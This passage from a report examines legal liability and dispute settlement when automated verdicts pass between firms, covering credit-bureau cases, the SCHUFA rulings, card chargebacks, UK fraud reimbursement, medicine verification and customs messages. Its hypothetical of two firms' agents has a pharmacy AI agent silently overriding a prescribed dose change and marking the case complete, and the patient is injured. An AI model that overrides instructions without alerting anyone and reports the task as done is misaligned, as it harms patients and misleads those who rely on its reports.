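The auditors' totals also don't show how widely cases differed. Among HMRC's 14,156 cleared claimants, someone who missed a single payment would count the same as someone who went without for three months and fell behind on the rent. Newspapers described some of the hardest cases, but families who contact a newspaper are unlikely to be typical. HMRC's own performance measures mostly covered ineligible claims and savings, so they couldn't show how hardship varied either.

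Auditors would learn much more from a random sample of a few hundred cases. For each one, they would need to know which record was wrong, when the payment stopped, what evidence settled the matter and how many days passed before the family had the money again. When HMRC began its second rollout, it opened 50 new enquiries a week, had a separate team check every case and made follow-up calls to claimants, so it was well placed to collect that information.

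## Court rulings and liability law on verdicts passed down a chain

Unlike an auditor, a court can make someone pay for a wrong verdict, if the injured person finds a defendant who owed them a duty and can prove what happened. Both are harder when one firm produces the verdict and another acts on it, because each can blame the other. Judges in the United States and Europe have dealt with this mainly in cases about credit bureaus, firms that collect data on people's borrowing and sell it to lenders. Their rulings give some idea of what would happen if AI agents owned by different firms harmed someone.

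### A car buyer and a list of terrorists

On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez agreed on a price for a Nissan Maxima at a dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check on him and his wife. The credit bureau TransUnion supplied Ramirez's report, with an alert that his name matched one on a list kept by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury's sanctions office. A salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name.

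TransUnion had sold these alerts as an optional extra since 2002. Software from another company compared only the customer's first and last names with the list, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). Thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first and last name with someone on the list.

TransUnion already knew about the problem from an earlier case. It had flagged Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, as a match for Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971, and kept the alert for years despite her efforts to remove it. Cortez sued in 2005, and a jury awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages. A judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. TransUnion then required names to match exactly and began calling the result a "potential match", but it still did not compare dates of birth.

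The day after the refusal, Ramirez asked TransUnion for his credit file. He received two mailings:

| | First mailing | Second mailing, sent a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | His credit file | A letter calling his name a potential match to the OFAC list |
| OFAC alert | Not mentioned | Mentioned, but not as part of his credit report |
| Summary of his legal rights | Included | Missing |

Someone who read only the first mailing would have thought nothing was wrong. The second mailing disclosed the match but did not explain how to dispute it. Ramirez consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico.

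### Why most of the class recovered nothing from the Court

Ramirez sued for himself and everyone else who had received a similar letter between January and July 2011, 8,185 people in all. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in damages set by statute and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, over $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced this to about $40 million. In June 2021, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of the class could not sue in federal court.

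The majority held that a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete harm, even when Congress has created a right to sue. Harm to reputation counts if it closely resembles a harm that courts have traditionally recognised. The closest match here was defamation, which requires someone to pass a damaging statement to a third party.

TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 class members, including Ramirez, to potential creditors during those seven months. It argued that "potential match" was technically true, but the Court thought that calling someone a potential terrorist did much the same harm as calling them a terrorist. These members could therefore sue over TransUnion's careless matching.

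The other 6,332 could not, because both sides had agreed before trial that TransUnion had not sent their reports to potential creditors in that period. The U.S. Supreme Court compared their files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

These members argued that they had at least been at risk. The majority compared them to a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and has no claim for damages because she arrives safely. An imminent and substantial risk can justify an injunction, a court order to prevent the harm, but the members had not shown that their reports were likely to be sent out.

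The plaintiffs' better argument was that people usually ask for their credit file when they are about to borrow, so many of their reports had probably gone to lenders at some point in the 46 months the claim covered. The Court called this a "serious argument" but found the inference too weak to prove how many reports had gone out.

Only Ramirez could sue over the two mailings, because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened them. A confusing notice may keep recipients from noticing the error, in which case they are unlikely to have evidence that it misled them.

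In his dissent, Justice Thomas argued that Congress had given each consumer a personal right to accurate procedures and a complete file, and that for centuries people had been able to sue over the violation of such a right alone. The majority's rule has a practical drawback that supports his view. A bureau can hold thousands of wrong verdicts without owing damages in federal court until a dealer or bank asks for one, and by then the person may already have lost the car.

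An error can still be unlawful even if no one has used it. The majority left enforcement to the government, and *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, an article by the law firm BCLP, suggested that similar suits might move to state courts with looser rules.

After the ruling, the parties settled for $9 million. In *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the 1,853 class members did not have to file a claim, while the other 6,332 had to show that TransUnion had sent their alert to a third party during the same seven months. Of those 6,332, 305 filed claims, and the administrator accepted 147. So the agreed facts the Supreme Court relied on seem to have been wrong for at least 147 people. Each qualifying member was due to receive more than $2,200.

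### Correcting a credit report before anyone uses it

A person who cannot sue over an unused verdict can still ask the bureau to correct it. Suppose Leah Ortiz, an invented consumer, finds a former flatmate's card debt on her credit report. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, her complaint normally travels as follows:

1. Ortiz tells the bureau that the debt is not hers.
2. The bureau notifies the lender within five business days. It usually does so through e-OSCAR, an online system that reduces the complaint to a standard form with short codes.
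3. The lender compares the form with its own records and replies that the entry is correct, needs changing or should be deleted.
4. The bureau acts on the reply and tells Ortiz the result, usually within 30 days of her complaint.

Bureaus tend to accept the lender's answer, so the lender's record often takes precedence in practice, although the Act does not say that it does. The lender is then judging a complaint about its own data. If the mistake is in the record it consults, the comparison will confirm it. Card networks, by contrast, have a procedure that specifies who settles disputes between banks.

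The default outcome is better for Ortiz. If nobody can verify the debt, the bureau must delete it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, reported in 2012 that credit bureaus passed about 85% of disputed items to the lenders and other firms that had supplied them. At that time, the bureaus generally did not forward the documents consumers sent in, so a lender could reject Ortiz's complaint without seeing her best evidence.

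Federal appeals courts have required more than this from both credit bureaus and lenders. In Cushman v. Trans Union (1997), the court held that a bureau may have to look beyond the lender's answer, depending on the cost and on whether the bureau has reason to doubt the lender. In Johnson v. MBNA (2004), the court held that the law required a reasonable investigation and upheld a jury award of $90,300 against a bank whose staff had done little more than compare the complaint with their computer records.

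In January 2025, the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million for failures that included ignoring consumers' evidence. The bureau also sued Experian, alleging that it conducted sham investigations. Experian denied the allegation.

Ortiz also has to complain to a bureau. If she writes only to the lender, she generally cannot sue it under the Act for failing to investigate, because that right depends on the lender receiving the complaint through a bureau.

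### When a score counts as the decision

Nobody disputed that the dealer in Ramirez's case had acted on the alert. In a similar German case, the credit bureau SCHUFA denied having decided anything. SCHUFA sells scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, based on the past behavior of people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA.

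OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA would avoid both rules if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision.

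In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that view in three steps:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning, which can include the calculation of a credit score.
2. SCHUFA's calculation was automated.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

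Under the CJEU's ruling, producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The court wanted to close a gap in who must explain the score. Otherwise, the bank might have that duty but would generally lack the information to fulfill it, and SCHUFA, which has the information, would not have to explain anything.

In the mathematical models of Naumov and Tao, the bank would be responsible because it could have granted the loan despite a poor score, but the CJEU looked at what banks usually did. A firm near the start of a chain therefore cannot avoid responsibility just by leaving the last step to someone who almost always follows its verdict.

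The ruling depends on that "almost always", which the CJEU did not test. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* points out that the German court framed its question as though the score played a determining role. It is also unclear how often a lender has to follow a score before it "draws strongly" on the score. A bank that refuses 95% of applicants with low scores presumably does, but one that refuses 60% might not.

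A second case shows what an explanation should contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says the firm must explain the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. The firm cannot meet this duty just by handing over the algorithm. It may be appropriate to explain how different data would have changed the result.

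If the firm objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The conflict is then resolved by someone with access to the file, whereas the parents whose Child Benefit stopped because of travel records could not inspect those records.

### Proving that the score mattered

A rejected applicant still had to prove that the score had determined the outcome, and the bank held most of the evidence. German courts disagreed about how much proof to require.

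| Court | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Bamberg Regional Court | March 2025 | Inferred the score's importance from its commercial use and from banks' letters |
| Bayreuth Regional Court | April 2025 | Required SCHUFA to explain the weight of each input, despite its claim to secrecy |
| Munich Higher Regional Court | July 2025 | Refused to prohibit scoring where the claimant had not shown a decision based on the score |
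| Wiesbaden Administrative Court | November 2025 | Required an individual explanation of a score of 85.96% after a bank refused a loan |

PayTechLaw describes the Bamberg case, and PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes the Wiesbaden case. The other two positions come from summaries of LG Bayreuth (2025) and OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025). The Bayreuth court also accepted that a person could claim compensation for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque scoring can cause.

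Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed the question on 21 October 2026 with what Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls the "lightning and thunder rule". If SCHUFA sends a score and the lender refuses the contract immediately afterwards, courts presume that the score caused the refusal, so the applicant no longer needs the bank's internal records to prove this.

SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals. The Dresden court had ordered it to disclose its weightings almost regardless of whether a score had affected a contract, and that court must now examine each score separately. But the judgments reject SCHUFA's general claim to secrecy, as Rijo (2026) explains in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. They also name six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

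Hubrig objects that people can now get the fuller explanation only after losing the loan or the flat. As in Ramirez, the court made a remedy depend on whether someone further down the chain had used the verdict. The German rule is less harsh because people can still see their stored data and correct errors without first being refused. But someone who wants to know why their score is low before applying for a mortgage may have to apply and be refused first.

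The judgments concern letters that SCHUFA sent in 2023. SCHUFA has since begun introducing a new score, and a new German law on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026, so later disputes may turn out differently.

Applicants can also complain about both firms instead of choosing one. One Austrian did so before the country's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), naming the credit bureau KSV1870 and the energy supplier.

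### When two firms' agents disagree

Suppose Nadia Brandt, an invented patient, takes a blood thinner and her doctor lowers the dose. The clinic's AI agent, built by Firm X, sends the change to her pharmacy. The pharmacy's agent, built by Firm Y, treats the new dose as a typing error and supplies the old one. Both agents mark the case as complete, and nobody has the job of settling the conflict. Brandt takes too much of the drug and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

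The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. Brandt could therefore sue Firm X, Firm Y or both. If both are liable, she can recover the full amount from either, and neither can reduce what it owes her by blaming the other. The clinic and the pharmacy did not make the software, so claims against them would normally depend on national law.

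The directive also lets a court order the firms to disclose the evidence they have once Brandt presents a plausible case. If a firm refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, though Brandt must still show that it was likely.

Proving a defect could still be hard, because each agent may have worked as designed. Brandt's best argument is that courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the one in question. A pharmacy agent that overrides a clinic's message without alerting anyone looks unsafe by that standard, even if spotting typing errors is a sensible feature.

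If Brandt had instead lost a flat because of the disagreement, she would have no claim under the directive, which does not cover purely financial loss. She might have one under the GDPR, which allows compensation for financial and other harm from unlawful data processing. The SCHUFA ruling would help her bring that claim against Firm X's client if the second agent had simply followed the first. It would help much less if the second agent had overruled the first, as the pharmacy's did, because the second agent would not have drawn strongly on the earlier verdict.

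The EU AI Act gives her no separate right to compensation, but it could produce useful records. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the firms that provide and use them must keep those logs for at least six months. A provider that builds another firm's component into a high-risk system must have a written agreement with that firm about information and technical access. But Firms X and Y may have no contract, since their agents interacted only because a clinic sent a prescription to a pharmacy.

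Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under those later dates, Brandt could not yet rely on the logging duty. In 2025, the Commission also abandoned a proposed AI liability directive that would have made some negligence claims easier to prove.

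California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Brandt could sue both developers, the clinic and the pharmacy, and none of them could use that defence. They could still dispute what caused the injury, argue that it was unforeseeable or blame one another.

| Law | Whom Brandt could sue | Evidence | Main difficulty |
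|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Firm X and Firm Y | Court-ordered disclosure and some presumptions | Showing a defect; no cover for purely financial loss |
| EU AI Act | Nobody for compensation under the Act itself | Logs, if the systems are high-risk and the duty applies | Its duties may not cover the link between the two firms |
| California's AB 316 | Both developers, the clinic and the pharmacy | Ordinary pre-trial disclosure | Defendants can still blame each other |

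### Is there a liability gap?

Srinivasan, a law student writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website in 2026, argues that lawmakers have assumed a single agent with identifiable people behind it. But an orchestrator may choose specialist agents from several companies during a task, so no person selects the combination that causes the harm.

Chained automated systems create problems for three established legal ideas. Product liability usually assumes that a manufacturer chose its components in advance. An employer's liability depends on who authorised the work. A court dividing blame between several wrongdoers needs to know what each contributed, and that is nearly impossible if nobody recorded what passed between the agents. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees important gaps, especially for the developers of AI models.

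AB 316's wording covers any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI, so Srinivasan's criticism that the law does not specify which of three companies loses the defence seems less convincing. Deciding how to divide the damages is harder.

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin see less need for new legal categories. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that courts can hold the people and companies behind an AI system to objective standards such as reasonable care.

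Courts have also ruled on cases in which the injured person could not prove who had caused the injury. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose it was, so California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he had not fired it. In Ybarra v. Spangard (1944), a patient woke from surgery with an injured shoulder, and the same court required the doctors and nurses to explain what had happened while he was unconscious.

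Brandt could cite both cases, though neither fits perfectly. Both hunters had been careless, but one of her two agents may have done nothing wrong. The hospital staff had all been in or near one operating room, whereas Firms X and Y may never have heard of each other.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) proposes a simpler test based on promise theory, which models how independent agents cooperate. Under this test, whoever receives an output is responsible for accepting it and acting on it. The pharmacy's agent was therefore responsible for rejecting the clinic's change, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it.

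That answer works quite well for Brandt but badly for OQ. A bank that cannot see how SCHUFA calculates a score would struggle to judge it, which is why the CJEU placed duties on SCHUFA. Burgess also assigns final responsibility to the end user who chose to rely on the chain, but Brandt only collected her medicine.

The two sides are closer than they appear. In Brandt's case there are plenty of possible defendants, and her main problem would be proving what each agent received and did. Srinivasan's first proposal addresses this by requiring a record of every handoff, naming the agent, its instructions, its output and its developer. Tools that try to identify which agent failed would need much the same information.

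She also proposes a verifiable identity for each agent and explicit rules for dividing liability, such as a presumption that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible. A presumption modeled on the German lightning and thunder rule would also cover Brandt's case, which had no orchestrator. If harm closely followed an agent's verdict, a court could presume that the verdict caused it unless the firm proved otherwise. Firms would then have a reason to keep good logs, which they could use to clear themselves.

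### Who gets as far as a court

Litigation can uncover facts that firms would not publish, because parties have to hand over documents and witnesses testify under oath. But it is a poor way to measure how often chained verdicts are wrong. Most people never ask for their credit files, and the 8,185 people in Ramirez's class were only those who had done so in a period of about seven months.

The cost of suing keeps many other cases out of court. Statutory damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act are between $100 and $1,000 per person, so lawyers usually need a large class or the prospect of punitive damages to take a case. A customer who loses a €10 phone contract would rarely find it worth suing, and the one in Austria who did was an exception. People also have to realise that a verdict caused their loss, which is harder when each firm sees only its own part of the chain.

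Cases that do go ahead take a long time. Ramirez tried to buy his car in February 2011, and the court approved the settlement in December 2022. OQ complained to the regulator in 2018 and waited until 2023 for the CJEU's ruling. If disputes between AI agents take as long, the first rulings from top courts will concern systems that their owners replaced years earlier.

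## Payment, medicine and customs networks that name who settles a conflict

Networks that handle millions of cases cannot wait years for a court, as Ramirez did, so some decide in advance who will settle a conflict or bear its cost. Card networks rule on disputes, British payment firms split the cost of fraud, medicine makers in Europe investigate alerts, and US customs combines several agencies' clearances into one message.

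### A disputed card purchase

Hannah Okafor, a hypothetical customer, pays $180 by card for a coat from an online shop. The courier's system records a delivery, but Okafor says it never arrived. Her bank and the shop now have conflicting information about the sale.

A Mastercard dispute can go through six steps. The deadlines and fees here come from *Mastercard Chargeback Process*, a guide by Chargebacks911, a company that helps shops fight disputes.

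1. Okafor complains, and her bank files a chargeback, which takes the $180 back from the shop.
2. The shop sends evidence, such as the courier's record, through its own bank. This response is called a second presentment.
3. If Okafor's bank still disagrees, it has 45 days to start pre-arbitration, the last chance to settle without a ruling.
4. The shop can accept liability, which costs it the $180 plus a fee, or decline.
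5. If the shop declines, Okafor's bank has 10 days to drop the case or ask Mastercard to rule.
6. Mastercard decides who is liable, and the loser pays $500 in fees.

Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) also includes an appeal process, so a ruling may not quite end the case.

Visa's time limits are similar. A cardholder usually has 120 days to dispute a purchase, or up to 540 days for some late deliveries, according to Chargeflow, another company that handles disputes for shops. Each response stage lasts 30 days, and the deadline to file for arbitration is 10 days after pre-arbitration. Stripe's *Chargeback arbitration* explains that if the customer's bank rejects the shop's evidence, Visa issues an automated first decision, which the shop can challenge only under certain conditions.

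Visa makes its final ruling by reviewing whether each side followed the rules, including whether the evidence suited that type of dispute and arrived on time, according to ChargebackStop's *When chargebacks escalate*. It does not need to find out where the coat went. This probably makes cases quicker to decide, but a shop that misses one requirement loses, even if it was honest and the sale was reasonable.

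Few small disputes are worth taking to arbitration. Suppose the shop has a probability w of winning a dispute over an amount A. It loses A if it accepts liability, and A + $500 if it goes to arbitration and loses. Ignoring staff time and smaller fees, arbitration is worthwhile only if w is greater than 500/(A + 500).

| Amount in dispute | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| $50 | 91% |
| $180 | 74% |
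| $500 | 50% |
| $2,000 | 20% |

The same calculation applies to Okafor's bank if it would otherwise refund her from its own money. Arbitration over a $180 coat would be worthwhile to both sides only if each thought it had at least a 74% chance of winning, and at least one of them would have to be wrong. The shop might still decline pre-arbitration, hoping the bank will back down. For small sums, the main effect of having an arbiter may be to make one side give up.

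The networks also charge for delay. According to Chargebacks911's *Visa Rule Changes*, an American shop that lets a Visa dispute expire has paid $7 instead of $1 since April 2025, and one that ignores a pre-arbitration message can expect to pay $15. Banks can also face fees for raising too many disputes. Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules* describes a $5 fee for each dispute above set thresholds when a US bank's ratio of disputes to sales exceeds 150% of the regional average. A bank that wrongly stops too many payments in a sanctions check faces no comparable charge from the other banks in the chain.

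Stripe, which processes payments for many online shops, does not support arbitration (Chargeflow, 2026). A shop that uses Stripe may therefore have to accept the decision made at an earlier stage, even if it has a strong case.

### When an AI agent does the shopping

In 2025, Visa announced Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard announced Mastercard Agent Pay, services that let AI agents pay by card. The agent uses a digital token instead of the card number. The token can help show which agent made a purchase, but a dispute may depend on what the customer asked the agent to buy.

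Suppose Okafor asks a shopping agent for waterproof boots under $150, and it buys a $140 pair that is only water-resistant. The order is within her budget and passes the fraud checks at the shop and her bank, so nobody notices a problem until she wears the boots in the rain.

This complaint does not fit the usual grounds for a chargeback. Okafor gave the agent permission to buy, so it would be hard to call the purchase fraud. The boots match the shop's description, so the shop did not send the wrong goods. The shop would probably win under the ordinary tests. The agent made the mistake, but a chargeback is a dispute between the customer's bank and the shop's bank, so the agent's developer would not have to pay or hand over its records.

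A firm that has no right to file an ordinary dispute can use Visa's compliance procedure if it lost money because another firm broke Visa's rules. The procedure could help Okafor's bank only if those rules covered the developer and the developer had broken one. To settle such cases reliably, a network would need rules on what counts as proof of a customer's instructions and who pays when an agent misreads them.

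Visa is also adding AI to the dispute process. One tool uses predictive models to help staff decide cases. Another summarises a shop's documents for the customer's bank and fills in response forms for the shop's bank. If the same model does both, it could omit the same fact from the form and the summary, and staff who compare only those two outputs would find that they agree.

### Splitting the bill for bank-transfer fraud

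In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The sending firm, which holds the victim's account, and the receiving firm, which holds the fraudster's, each have a chance to stop the payment. Since 7 October 2024, British rules have made the sending firm reimburse most victims and the receiving firm pay half the cost.

Colin Marsh, an invented victim, sends £4,100 for a kitchen that doesn't exist. Half goes to an account at one firm and half to an account at another. Marsh then tells his bank about the scam, and the *FPS Reimbursement Rules* (2026), which Pay.UK issues as operator of the Faster Payments transfer system, set these deadlines:

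| Deadline | Who must act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Two business hours after Marsh's report | Marsh's bank | Notifies the receiving firms |
| Three business days | Receiving firms | Can send evidence |
| Five business days | Marsh's bank | Decides and pays, unless it is waiting for information it has requested |
| 35 business days | Marsh's bank | Must decide in any case |
| Five business days after the bank asks for their share | Receiving firms | Pay it |

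Marsh's bank can deduct an excess of up to £100. If it deducts the full £100, it pays him £4,000 and collects £1,000 from each receiving firm. If it deducts nothing, it pays him £4,100 but still collects only £2,000 in total. If Marsh is vulnerable in a way that made it harder to protect himself, the bank cannot deduct the excess, and the receiving firms together pay half of the £4,100.

The equal split divides the cost without anyone deciding whose check failed. A receiving firm pays the same share whether it opened the fraudster's account carelessly or after thorough checks. This resembles the result for a veto chain, where every check that passes a bad payment could have stopped it. The split also saves work, since even a one-hour inquiry into each of the 301,500 reimbursable claims so far would have taken more than 300,000 hours.

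Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) chose the split partly to change how receiving firms behave. It argues in *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) that these firms need a financial reason to detect fraud because they provide the accounts that fraudsters use. Under an earlier voluntary code, many large banks reimbursed their own customers, but firms that received the fraudulent payments generally paid nothing.

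### When the two firms disagree about a claim

Under the rules, the firm whose customer lost the money decides whether a claim qualifies, even if a receiving firm disagrees. Suppose one of the receiving firms says that its account holder is a real kitchen fitter who went bankrupt, which would make the case a civil dispute that the scheme does not cover. Marsh's bank must consider this evidence, but it alone makes the decision.

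That firm is not neutral, because it wants to keep its customer and can recover half of what it pays. The law firm Simmons & Simmons warned in *Confirmation of mandatory reimbursement for APP fraud* that a receiving firm or the regulator might judge the same case differently. The scheme has no formal way to resolve such a disagreement, according to Erceg, Kopra and Freeman's *APP fraud reimbursement scheme*. PwC explained in *PSR confirms plans for banks to reimburse APP scam victims* that the PSR had left the industry to design one.

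The PSR does not rule on individual cases either. A customer whose claim fails can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The reimbursement rules do not require a receiving firm to contribute to anything the sending firm pays after closing a claim, even if an ombudsman ordered the payment. But Tenet Law's *What claims can PSPs expect* says the ombudsman can order either firm to pay, or divide the amount between them.

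Accepting Marsh's claim costs his bank about half the money. Rejecting it costs nothing unless Marsh complains and wins, in which case the bank may have to pay all of it. Erceg and colleagues report that the ombudsman overturns about a third of the rejections that customers challenge, although some of those cases predate the scheme. If every rejected customer complained and a third won, rejecting a claim would cost at most a third of its value on average, before staff time and case fees. The bank therefore has little financial reason to accept doubtful claims. Some firms reportedly reimburse every claim anyway, because detailed assessments cost too much.

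### What British firms have paid

The latest figures from the PSR (2026) cover the first 18 months of the scheme.

| | October 2024 to March 2026 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 438,300 | 86,500 |
| Reimbursable claims | 301,500 | 58,400 |
| Money returned to victims | £316 million | £72.6 million |
| Share of the money in reimbursable claims | 88% | 89% |
| Claims closed within five business days | 82% | 82% |
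| Claims rejected because the customer was not careful enough | 3% | 2% |

The 88% excludes the roughly 31% of claims that sending firms judged to be outside the scheme. All the data come from sending firms, and the PSR has no figures from receiving firms to compare them with. If a bank wrongly classed Marsh's claim as a civil dispute, its reimbursement rate would not fall.

Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) used a broader measure, the share of all confirmed scam losses that firms reimbursed, which rose from 54% before the scheme to 65% after it. The value of comparable scams fell by 21%, or about £73 million a year. The largest falls were at firms with the highest fraud rates before the scheme, as one would expect if the new costs had pushed them to act.

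That is fairly good evidence that splitting the cost reduced fraud, but firms were also improving their controls for other reasons. The comparison covers only about a year, so it includes few long-running scams. Losses from scams that sent money abroad, which the scheme doesn't cover, rose by £39 million a year. Some fraudsters may have moved to payments that nobody has to reimburse.

Firms also apply the same rules very differently. One rejected more than 25% of cases because the customer had been grossly careless, while others never used that exception. Firms identified between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable. Their customers differ, but probably not by that much, so Marsh's chances likely depend partly on where he banks.

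Collecting the other half has been difficult too. Between October 2024 and June 2025, only 67% of receiving firms paid their share within five days, according to the PSR's *Practical insights for consumers and firms*. The PSR could not tell how many of the rest paid late and how many did not pay at all. Some firms struggled to match payments to claims because the payer had used the wrong reference number.

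In *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026), firms said they spent a lot of time chasing contributions and resolving disputes about them. Large banks mainly use one claims system but need a second to reach some other firms, and some smaller firms still handle claims by email. Frontier Economics estimates that the scheme and related policies cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year beyond reimbursement, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud.

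The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The planned topics include claims that take longer than 35 business days and guidance on customer carelessness and civil disputes. They do not include a procedure for disputes between firms, though the PSR may still change the list.

### A medicine pack that does not match its record

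For most prescription medicines in the European Union, the maker puts a code on each pack and uploads the matching data to a central hub, which sends it to national databases. A pharmacist scans the pack before handing it over. If the scan and the record differ, the system raises an alert, according to rfxcel's *EU Hub Alerts and Compliance Risk*.

Suppose a pharmacist in Porto scans a box of blood pressure tablets and gets an alert. The box could be counterfeit, the maker could have shipped the batch before uploading its data, a serial number could be missing from the system, or the pharmacy's software or scanner could be faulty. The pharmacist can check the seal but can't see why the record doesn't match.

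EU law forbids the pharmacist to supply a pack that she has reason to think may not be genuine, so by default the box stays in the pharmacy. The organisations that run the databases must make sure somebody investigates immediately. Much of that work falls to the maker, which can check the data it uploaded. *Safety Features* summarises the British medicines regulator's early advice, from when Britain still used the system, that the company responsible for the medicine had to investigate data errors and notify the regulator if it suspected a fake.

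This gives the investigation to the party with the best access to the file, but that party's own mistake may have caused the alert. Lenders are in a similar position when they judge complaints about their own credit records. The maker has a stronger reason than a lender to investigate properly, though, because counterfeits harm its business.

In 2019, false alerts were so common that the default outcome became unworkable. About 3% of scans set one off, according to RAPS, an association for medical regulation professionals. The industry and pharmacy groups behind the European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), which runs the central hub, warned that up to 2,000 products could run short. They wanted pharmacists to keep dispensing packs that triggered false alerts until the rate fell at least a hundredfold.

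A hundredfold reduction would mean a rate of 0.03%. By December 2025, the rate across Europe was 0.08%, 56% lower than in January 2023 (Queirós, *EMVO and EMVS Update*). FiMVO (2026), which runs Finland's national system, reported a record low of about 0.01% there for 2025.

To see why this matters, suppose one pack in 100,000 is counterfeit and the system catches every one.

| Alert rate | Alerts for each counterfeit caught |
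|---|---|
| 3% (Europe, 2019) | 3,000 |
| 0.08% (Europe, December 2025) | 80 |
| 0.03% (the 2019 target) | 30 |
| 0.01% (Finland, 2025) | 10 |

An investigator who gets 3,000 alerts for each real counterfeit would soon learn to assume a data error, but with ten alerts per counterfeit, it makes sense to look at every box. The counterfeit rate here is invented, and the published rates may not all count alerts the same way, but the improvement is too large to come entirely from differences in counting.

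rfxcel, which sells software for tracking medicines, says that the number of alerts is still rising as countries end their transition periods. That could be true in those countries. Across Europe, however, the number of scans would have had to more than double since January 2023 for total alerts to rise while the rate fell by 56%.

### Several agencies and one customs message

American customs has to combine verdicts from agencies that check the same goods for different things. Suppose an importer ships 400 petrol generators to Savannah. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) decides whether to release the shipment, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks whether the engines meet emissions rules. Other agencies may have requirements too.

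CBP's *New ACE Cargo Release/PGA Message Set Glossary of Terms* defines the messages that Reed can receive. "Hold Intact" means that a particular agency wants to examine the goods. The agency can issue this message regardless of CBP's decision about release, and Reed must then send the whole shipment, unaltered, to a designated place. If he doesn't, CBP may order him to return the goods. After the examination, the agency lets the shipment proceed or refuses some or all of it.

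A combined message called "One USG" goes out only when the goods have arrived, Reed has submitted all the required data, and every agency that regulates the goods has let them proceed. Without this message, he might take CBP's release as permission to sell the generators and then learn that the EPA still had questions.

Automated checks produce some of these verdicts. In CBP's *Follow Up to 51740089, for Entries with EPA Data*, a filing automatically gets "May Proceed" if it passes every rule check and "Hold Intact" if it fails any. The same notice describes a fault that kept some agencies' messages from reaching importers. While technicians looked for the cause, the EPA emailed its decisions when necessary. During such a fault, goods may be cleared without the importer knowing, so the importer can't act on the clearance.

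The combined message doesn't resolve disagreements between agencies. If one agency clears the generators and another holds them, they stay held, as in any veto chain. But Reed can find out which agency stopped them and ask it why. CBP directs importers to an assigned representative for technical questions about customs messages and to a separate contact for questions about cargo release. Neither has an obvious power to overrule another agency.

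### How the designs compare with sanctions checks

In Joan Pryce's payment to Anton Varga, by contrast, nobody had the job of deciding between Bank A's pass and Bank B's stop.

| System | Whose decision counts | What happens meanwhile | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | The card network's | The shop is usually without the money | Possibly whether the goods arrived |
| British bank transfers | The sending firm's | The victim waits, normally up to 35 business days | Whose fraud check failed |
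| European medicine packs | The maker investigates, and a regulator hears about suspected fakes | The pharmacist keeps the pack | Little, if the investigation finds the cause |
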